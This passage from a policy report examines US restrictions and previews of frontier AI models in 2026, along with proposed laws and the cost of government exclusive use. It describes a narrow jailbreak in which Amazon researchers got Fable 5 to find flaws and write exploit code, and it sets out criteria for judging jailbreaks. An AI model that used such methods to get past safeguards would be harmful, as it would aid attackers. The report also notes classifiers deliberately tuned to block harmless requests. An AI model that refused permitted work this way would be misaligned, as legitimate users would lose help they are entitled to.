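The secrecy has drawn objections from across the political spectrum. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public would not know the criteria, the trusted partners or which companies the White House had invited. Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to stay just below the threshold. But this does not justify hiding the rules for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what a partner does. An electricity company could then see whether it qualified and object if the government passed it over.

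The federation is also concerned that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The NSA knows more about cyber attacks than almost any other agency, and the officials it has to consult may not have the expertise to challenge its tests. The federation would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors, while the government would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. But an extra assessment would take time, and the preview lasts no more than 30 days.

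Smaller developers have a more commercial complaint. Critics told Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026) that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A company that has read the framework can plan its launch around the preview, while a newcomer might learn only in the last month before launch that officials expect to see its model. Stan (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026) also reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the briefings. Most of these developers are at little disadvantage, because companies with less advanced systems will probably be outside the framework and can release their models without waiting. The disadvantage would be greatest for a small company whose model was about to cross the threshold. Publishing the procedural rules, without the classified tests, would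 remove most of the problem with few drawbacks.

The most serious criticism of the preview is that it has in effect become a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this criticism in June, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agreed that summer. The Center's paper accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it objects to restricting models in secret and without a court's involvement. A president could, for example, name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The paper wants any restriction to require disclosure and allow a challenge in court, and perhaps to let Congress overrule it.

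### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can give the government a clear legal power to hold back a model, and it could limit that power at the same time. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would rely on licensed private auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide, before each release, whether the model is safe enough.

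By early December there were three major proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from the publication Transformer. None is law. A revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would change the current situation most directly, by requiring government approval before an advanced model is released. A developer can currently release a model unless the government finds a legal way to stop it, but under Schiff's bill the developer would have to wait for approval, however long that took.

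*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group ARI, would let a senior official halt a model at once, but the emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The rules would apply only to developers that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. They would also apply to models that a developer used only internally, which the 30-day preview may never cover.

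A power to block a release, like a golden share, would not include a right to use the model. Sexton proposes that the law give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access, which would make the order's partner stage mandatory. Agencies that wanted a new model for their other work would still have to negotiate for it and, in most cases, pay.

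## The restricted releases of Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a new model to a small group of approved organisations before the public could use it. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI did it at the government's request with GPT-5.6 in June. Between those two releases, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then withdrew both models from all customers, and Fable 5, the public version, was unavailable for 19 days. The government had not paid to develop any of these models.

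### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

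Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source programs for flaws, and to test their defences with simulated attacks. Anthropic expected partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised to publish its own report within 90 days.

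Anthropic also paid for much of this work. It set aside up to $100 million in credits for using the model, an average of about $2 million per organisation. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations. It had discussed the model's abilities with US officials, but its announcement describes no public funding for the project.

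OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing is called Daybreak.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become harder than finding them.

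About 200 organisations now had access, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. A developer cannot select that many users by hand. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. If he was counting to the June launch, Anthropic had the model by about February, two months before most people knew it existed.

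### One model in two versions

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it wrote that it knew of no developer, itself included, with safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it judged its safeguards ready and launched Fable 5 for everyone. The change was probably less sudden than it looks, because Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

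Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for cyber attacks, risky biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival one. When they find something suspicious, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too cautious, so they also block many harmless requests.

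Mythos 5 had no such restrictions on cybersecurity work, and only Glasswing partners could use it at first. Anthropic planned a similar programme for selected biologists, who would get a version that could help with biology but not with hacking.

Anthropic found that more than 95 per cent of sessions with Fable, the public version, never switched to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable performed almost identically to the restricted version. On tests of cyber attack, however, Fable made no progress when the classifiers blocked its answers. A bank outside Glasswing could therefore get almost the same help with its accounts as a bank inside it, but not the same help with test attacks on its own network.

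Both versions cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep records of their use for 30 days so that it could look for attacks on the safeguards.

### The directive of 12 June

Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which blocked access for foreign governments, companies and individuals, Axios reported. The directive also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

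Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because the letter's directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. The letter had not ordered it to stop serving Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

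According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

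Developers call such a method a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities, such as everything a model knows about breaking into networks, while a narrow one unlocks a single kind of answer, which may be harmless. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method was narrow and consisted mainly of asking the model to read a program and fix its faults.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested could write the attack demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is correct, the directive did not stop anyone abroad from getting the help described in Amazon's report, because they could get it from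 a Chinese model.

The government could still reasonably have worried that people might find other jailbreaks. A narrow one had turned up within three days of the launch, and the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a universal one in a short test before the release. But outside testers, in a programme that paid for discoveries, had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

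### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Bloomberg saw and Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic described them as a set of US organisations. The restricted version, which could do the most damage if misused, became available again before the public one. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who used the model, since it could check a short list of American organisations.

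The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce. On 30 June Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, could regain access to Mythos 5.

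One of Anthropic's concessions was to train a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases. But the classifier also interrupted more harmless programming work, so the product was slightly less useful when customers regained access to it.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access, for evaluation only, to any model that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security. Officials would be able to test both the model and its safeguards, working alongside Anthropic's engineers. The company would provide "a significant compute allocation" for the government's testing and research. Free computing could be very valuable to CAISI, the government's testing unit, because its budget is so small.

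Neither Anthropic nor the US government has fully explained why the controls ended when they did. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* noted that several news outlets credited industry criticism and fears that foreign rivals would gain ground. It called this analysis rather than an official explanation. The new classifier gave officials a technical reason to change their minds, but these pressures may have made them more willing to accept it.

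### GPT-5.6: from 20 partners to everyone

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 series on 26 June, the day Anthropic got permission to restore some access to Mythos 5. The series has three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, which is faster and cheaper. OpenAI had shown them to the government beforehand and planned to release them widely. It limited the launch at the White House's request, after consulting the science and cybersecurity offices there. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* attributes this account to Politico.

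About 20 organisations got the models first. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that these organisations used the models through Amazon's cloud. Fortune wrote that officials wanted to keep advanced hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states.

Sol's abilities gave some grounds for concern. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, it did about as well as Mythos Preview with a third as many output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack but did not put together a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "critical" level in its safety rules.

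The case for holding back Terra was weaker. OpenAI described its performance as competitive with that of GPT-5.5, which was already on sale at twice the price. Officials may still have had a reason to test Terra, because all three new models had improved at cyber tasks. But during the delay, a customer who used GPT-5.5 to summarise documents was paying twice as much for similar work.

CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release. OpenAI released it the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The preview had lasted 13 days.

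### Who chose the trusted partners?

In July the White House denied that it was choosing who had access to new models. The evidence differs for the two companies. The government had the final say over access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic could not legally restore it for anyone the directive covered without the government's approval. Even American organisations had to wait for Lutnick's letter.

It is less clear who chose the first users of OpenAI's model. The company called them "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI picked them and sent officials the names. Axios described them as government-approved, and so did *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's description and theirs could both be accurate if OpenAI proposed a list and officials could object to it. The White House could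 then truthfully say that it had not chosen the companies, even though it could have blocked any of them.

The June executive order has the developer and the government choose partners together but sets no criteria. OpenAI did not name its 20 partners or say what kinds of organisation they were, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included a government agency. Such an agency would have had early use of the model as well as a say in who else got it. A company that was left out could not tell whether to complain to OpenAI or the White House.

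Glasswing was more open in this respect. Anthropic named its 11 launch partners and described the kinds of organisation it added later. It also took responsibility for choosing them, so a hospital software company that wanted the model at least knew to ask Anthropic.

### What customers lost

The table counts days from the announcement, launch or withdrawal of each model to the next wider release.

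| Model | Who could use it while access was restricted | How long the restriction lasted | What others could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | 63 days, until the launch of Fable 5 | Older Claude models |
| Fable 5 | No customers | 19 days (12 June to 1 July) | Opus 4.8 or a rival model |
| Mythos 5 | No customers at first, then a set of US organisations | 14 days until the first partners returned; longer for the others | Opus 4.8 or a rival model |
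| GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations | 13 days (26 June to 9 July) | GPT-5.5 or a rival model |

Bove reported that the Fable 5 suspension lasted two weeks, while *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reported three.

Fable's suspension did the most damage because customers had already started using the model. A company that had begun a large project with Fable on 10 June had to stop or change models two days later, whereas one waiting for GPT-5.6 could keep using GPT-5.5 until July. The payments company Stripe, which tested Fable before its launch, reported that it used the model to make a change across 50 million lines of code in one day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. A customer planning a similar job could not count on Opus 4.8 to do it equally well.

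Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscribers' plans at no extra charge from 9 to 22 June, and then to charge for it separately until the company had enough computing capacity. Because of the withdrawal, subscribers lost the last ten days of this included access. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic included it for another week, but only for up to half of each subscriber's weekly usage limit. After 7 July, subscribers had to buy credits to use it.

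The two companies' restrictions overlapped from 26 June until Fable's return on 1 July, so the public could use neither Anthropic's newest model nor OpenAI's. Customers who lose one supplier usually switch to another, but this works less well when the same government restricts both.

Anthropic's account of the suspension gives no figure for lost sales. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $122 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so losing every customer for 19 days would have cost it roughly $2.3 billion. The actual loss must have been much smaller, because the company kept selling all its other models and still earned revenue from customers who moved from Fable to Opus 4.8. It lost revenue when customers postponed work, used a cheaper model or went to a competitor, and some who left may have stayed away after Fable returned.

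Foreign customers had more reason than Americans to worry about losing access again. Everyone lost Fable for the same 19 days only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. If it builds a system that can, the government could cut off only foreigners next time. That would be closer to how the armed forces kept a better GPS signal for themselves.

The directive made no exception for allied governments, even for the British government testers who had helped examine Fable's safeguards before its launch. Glasswing's foreign partners could not use Mythos 5 either. They may have kept Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. If so, they lost rather little, because Mythos 5 was in most cases only comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, though much cheaper.

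At EFAI's launch in December, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen cited American and Chinese restrictions on technology as a reason for Europe to invest, and she may have had Fable in mind. But European governments had begun planning a joint laboratory before the June directive, so the directive cannot have been their original reason.

### Does restricting a model make people safer?

A restricted release gives defenders a head start, which is useful only if they can repair software before attackers get a similar model. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such a model within 6 to 12 months. The head start was already running out 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, when OpenAI announced Sol, which matched Mythos Preview on at least one hacking test. It was still valuable, because Glasswing's partners had found thousands of flaws in that time.

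It would have been much less valuable with only 20 partners and 13 days, because even the executive order's 30 days may be too short for repairs. The GPT-5.6 preview makes more sense as extra time for testing, because CAISI was examining the models throughout. But OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated attempts to break the safeguards, and the government could have run its own tests before the launch date.

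OpenAI accepted the preview as the quickest way to a general release but did not want it to become normal practice. It objected that such restrictions keep the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. This objection is strong when access is limited to a short list of unnamed companies, but weaker for Glasswing, which chose its partners because so many people depended on their software. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to object, because it could not sell a finished product to most of its customers.

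The blogger thezvi made a more technical objection to the government's treatment of Fable in *AI #173*, about a week into the suspension. He wrote that the "fix" officials wanted was impossible because a model that can write secure code has to recognise insecure code, and an attacker can use the same knowledge. Anthropic could therefore either stop trying to block such requests or take away much of the model's ability to program.

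Anthropic found a fix that satisfied the government within two weeks, so in that sense he was wrong. But the new classifier worked partly by blocking more requests for ordinary programming, which is a mild version of the second option. If the government asks for a similar repair after every narrow jailbreak, the public version could get steadily worse at harmless work while determined attackers look for the next gap.

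For this reason, the standard for intervening may matter more than the safeguards themselves. Anthropic warned that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same rule to everyone. The company proposed judging each jailbreak by four things:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
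- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could discover it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two, because it revealed only ordinary flaws that weaker models could also find. A method that let any user take over a power grid with one request would score high on all four. Officials would still disagree about cases in between, but with a published scale, a developer could at least see why officials had acted.

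Dean Ball, a policy writer, had supported early government testing in his May proposal with Frazier. The GPT-5.6 preview met some of the proposal's conditions, because CAISI ran the tests and they took about two weeks. But Ball and Frazier also wanted the testers to use published methods, and by then officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. The Fable directive was further from the proposal because it came after the launch and without warning.

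Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process. It disagreed with the Commerce Department about how officials had used their power and whether Fable was dangerous enough to justify using it.

### Anthropic's own pauses in November

On 30 November Amodei announced three voluntary measures, and Anthropic said no security incident had prompted them. The measures apply to different stages of a model's life cycle, though news headlines sometimes treated them as one.

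| Measure | What Anthropic stops doing | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pre-training its next model, until January at the earliest | Other research, and work on models it has already trained |
| Pause on general release | Putting new frontier models on public sale | Sell its existing models |
| 14-day wait | Using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Use the model for other purposes |

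Only the pause on general release directly affects what customers can buy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company introduced it so that safety and security measures could keep up with its models. It is a delayed release in the strict sense, because it ends when the company's filters against misuse have improved rather than on a fixed date. Because the pause applies to "general" release, Anthropic could still give a new model to trusted partners, as it did in April. The gap between the public version and the most capable one could therefore widen while the pause lasts.

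Any effect of the training delay on customers would come later, because pre-training happens early in a model's development. The delay of at least six weeks could push back a launch that is still many months away. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

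The 14-day wait restricts Anthropic rather than its customers. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, it begins when the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier". Until it ends, Anthropic may not use the model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei sees this as a first step towards preventing models from building their own successors without human guidance. The wait would not give a government or anyone else early use of the model, but it would slightly reduce one advantage developers have over outside customers, their researchers' immediate access to new models.

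The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of these measures. If Anthropic's two-week wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. These are median results from a model with wide margins of error, and Lifland thinks the training-delay estimate is slightly too low.

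Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and lets a government agency extend the wait. He also wants officials to be able to block a dangerous model, even one used only inside the company, under a defined procedure that avoids secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports that power but doubts that any procedure can prevent disputed judgements, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well. Until Congress passes such a law, the 14-day wait remains an experiment, and Anthropic decides for itself which of its models advance the frontier.

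## What a period of exclusive use would cost

No government is known to have paid Anthropic or OpenAI to hold back a model in 2026, so that year's restrictions provide no price for exclusive use. A developer free to refuse would want to be paid at least as much as it expected to lose. For a company of Anthropic's size, that would be about $2.6 billion for three months if a quarter of the affected business went to rivals. A year of exclusive use could cost more than $20 billion, and a rival would probably have a comparable model within the first few months.

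### The lowest payment a developer could accept

payment = P + L − C

- P is the profit lost while the developer withholds the model. It is calculated before computing costs, because C counts those separately.
- L is the profit lost later, after the model goes on sale, because some customers moved to rivals and have not yet come back.
- C is the computing cost the developer saves by serving fewer customers.

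The payment covers only exclusivity. The government would pay for its own use of the model separately, at the normal price.

P is smaller than the new model's expected sales, because most customers would keep using the developer's older models. The developer loses money only when customers leave, buy less or never sign up. It can forecast these losses from its own records, though not precisely. L is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how good the rivals' models are and how hard it is for customers to switch back.

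Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this partly to the company's models having become weaker relative to others in practical use. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation. Withholding a new model would be expensive if Mowshowitz is right, but it might matter much less if demand is nearing saturation.

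C is easier to estimate. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers who paid it $16.28 billion, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic could not save all of this, because it cannot cancel many of its computing contracts. It could save more by using the freed chips to replace higher-priced short-term computing, on which it spent $5 billion in the third quarter.

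### A worked example

The example uses a developer like Anthropic and these assumptions:

- Revenue is $6 billion a month. Anthropic averaged $5.65 billion in the third quarter, and Sacra estimates that it had reached a rate of about $6.7 billion by the end of October.
- Customers would do 40 per cent of their work, measured by revenue, on the new model. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, as Azhar (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, but the company usually releases several in that time.
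- Each dollar of lost revenue reduces profit by 90 cents before computing costs. Anthropic counts the cloud companies' share of sales as revenue and then as a marketing cost, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The 10 cents allowed for this and other costs is a guess.
- The developer saves 5 cents of computing for each dollar of lost revenue, a third of the usual cost.
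- Lost customers return evenly over the four months after the model goes on sale, which costs as much as losing all of them for two months. This is also a guess.

Suppose the contract lasts three months and customers take a quarter of the affected work to rivals. The affected revenue is 40 per cent of $6 billion a month, or $2.4 billion.

revenue lost during the contract = 0.25 × $2.4 billion × 3 = $1.8 billion

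revenue lost later = 0.25 × $2.4 billion × 2 = $1.2 billion

P = 0.90 × $1.8 billion = $1.62 billion

L = 0.90 × $1.2 billion = $1.08 billion

C = 0.05 × $3.0 billion = $0.15 billion

payment = $1.62 billion + $1.08 billion − $0.15 billion = $2.55 billion

The twelve-month figures also assume that the contract covers the developer's later models. OpenAI released a new main model about every seven weeks between August 2025 and April 2026, and Anthropic released a new Opus model about every twelve weeks between May 2025 and April 2026, judging by the release dates in an Epoch AI table. A contract for one model would therefore let the developer sell its successor after a few months, leaving the government with exclusive use of an outdated model. With later models covered, the affected share of revenue is 40 per cent for the first six months and 80 per cent for the rest of the year.

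| Length of contract | 10% of affected work goes to rivals | 25% goes | 50% goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $0.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Three months | $1.0 billion | $2.6 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Twelve months, including later models | $4.5 billion | $11.2 billion | $22.4 billion |

Few businesses would change supplier over a one-month delay, so the first column is the most plausible for the shortest contract. After a year without a new model, the supplier could easily lose half the affected work. On those assumptions, a one-year contract costs about 37 times as much as a one-month contract.

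A few large customers could change the result on their own. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, or an average of $300 million a month each in this example. If one of them had planned to move all its work to the new model but left instead, the developer would lose an eighth of the affected revenue. Kahn points out that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

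The example also leaves out growth. If the developer would otherwise have grown by 47 per cent over the three months, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, but did not grow at all, it would miss about $5.4 billion of revenue, compared with the $3 billion it loses in the example. A developer that expected its next model to bring in many new customers would therefore ask for much more than $2.55 billion.

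The payment does not compensate customers. Claude Opus 5.5 cut their cost per task by 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A company that spent $100,000 a month on Opus 5 could have done the same work for $60,000. If a government had bought exclusive use of the new model, that company would have kept paying the extra $40,000 a month. Anthropic would have received that money, so withholding a cheaper model may cost a developer less than the formula suggests.

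### How long the advantage would last

A government with exclusive use of a model has an advantage only until others can get a comparable one. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model. By that score, a rival overtook the leading developer's best model five times between August 2025 and March 2026.

| Leading model | Release date | First rival with a higher score | Days until the rival's release |
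|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |

The median is 23 days. Many of these scores are too close for the tests to separate reliably, but that also means customers had a comparable model to choose.

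A contract covering later models would have looked better, because OpenAI had the highest score on about 222 of the 259 days between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But its leads were usually small. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1.1 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. That lead was equal to about four weeks of progress.

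Models with open weights take longer to catch up. They have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. Other estimates differ, partly because they use different tests. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI put the same model about eight months behind (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). V4 was roughly level with American models on the tests DeepSeek selected, but behind on tests that CAISI chose in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, similarly found a gap of four to six months on public tests, which developers can train for, and eight to ten months on private ones.

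The gap also depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 passed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building websites and app screens (Axios, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for less than six weeks, and GPT-5.6 for nine days. The gap is wider in cyber attack and defence, where the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a figure of 6 to 7 months.

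These figures compare an open model with older closed ones, so they do not predict when open models will match today's leader. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, scored 51 points and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5, the leader at the time, scored 60. If the leader has made an unusually large jump, open models may need much longer than the average gap to match it.

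The relevant lag depends on whom the government wants to exclude. If it wants an advantage over other businesses and agencies in its own country, that advantage ends as soon as a rival developer sells a comparable closed model. A hostile state may be unable to buy that model openly, but it can download open weights. Open-weight developers might take longer to match a model if they cannot study its answers.

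The twelve-month contract would cost the government $11.2 billion. That is $3.3 billion for each month of advantage if a comparable closed model appears after 103 days, and nearly $15 billion if one appears after 23 days. If only open-weight models count as competitors and they catch up after six and a half months, it is $1.7 billion. In cyber work, the government could not count on the longest of these periods. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were two of the largest jumps in ability it had measured, and their developers announced them only 16 days apart.

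### What the contract would have to say

The contract should define the model by its capabilities as well as by name, so that it also covers close relatives and unreleased systems. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" slightly more capable than Mythos 5, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic单季收入破百亿，比Mythos 5还强的模型又曝光* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of 449 real problems from Anthropic's own research and engineering, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for programming and for producing data, but the company had no plans to release it, so a contract for "the next model released" would not have covered it.

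The developer would almost certainly insist on using the model internally. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A ban on internal use could therefore cost far more than the lost sales in the formula. A more realistic contract would allow research but forbid the developer to train a smaller model for sale on the model's answers during the exclusive period. The government would also want an option on the successor model.

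The government could ask for the contract to end when a comparable model becomes available elsewhere, so that it does not pay for an advantage it no longer has. The two sides would need to agree in advance on the tests, an independent organisation to run them and the score that counts as comparable. Private tests would be better, since rivals could train for public ones. The price would then need two parts, because the developer would still face later losses if the contract ended early. In the worked example, these would be a fixed fee of $1.02 billion and a monthly fee of $510 million. If a rival caught up after one month, the government would pay $1.53 billion instead of $2.55 billion.

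If a rival releases a comparable model before the exclusive period begins, the government should be able to withdraw without paying the fixed fee, and the developer should be free to sell its own model at once. Holding the model back would damage the developer most in this case, because customers could switch to a better model than the ones it already sells. The two sides could instead agree to convert the contract to one for priority use.

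An auditor would need a list of every model the developer has trained and records of who used each one, but not the models' weights. The list and records would show whether the developer had let favoured customers try the model, or had kept a better one from the government. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, can prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing its weights, according to Sacra. It could help a government check that it was using the model it had paid for, but not whether anyone else was using it too. Anthropic has no plans to put FlashProve into use.

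### Priority use and reserved computing

Priority use would be much cheaper than exclusive use if it did not delay the launch. The government would start using the model while the developer was still testing it, so the developer would lose no sales and would need payment only for computing and staff time. If the government's head start delayed the launch by a month, the cost would be the same as for a one-month exclusive contract, $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion in the first two columns of the table.

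Anthropic's contract with SpaceX gives one guide to the price of reserved computing. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC. At that rate, 1 per cent of the capacity would cost $37.5 million for three months.

The developer might have to turn away other customers to free those chips. If each dollar of revenue takes 15 cents of computing, $37.5 million of computing could bring in $250 million of sales, and a developer with no spare capacity would want close to that amount. Even so, the government would pay about a tenth of the price of exclusive use, and it would still have its reserved capacity after a rival released a better model.

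If the government wants to keep one dangerous ability from others, it could buy exclusive use of that ability alone. Suppose advanced cyber work brings in 2 per cent of the developer's revenue instead of the 40 per cent in the worked example. With the other assumptions unchanged, three months of exclusive use would cost about $128 million. That is far more than the roughly $2 million a month that the Pentagon's mapping agency paid for the Ikonos pictures, but less than the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 AI agreements.

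### Who would refuse, and who might accept

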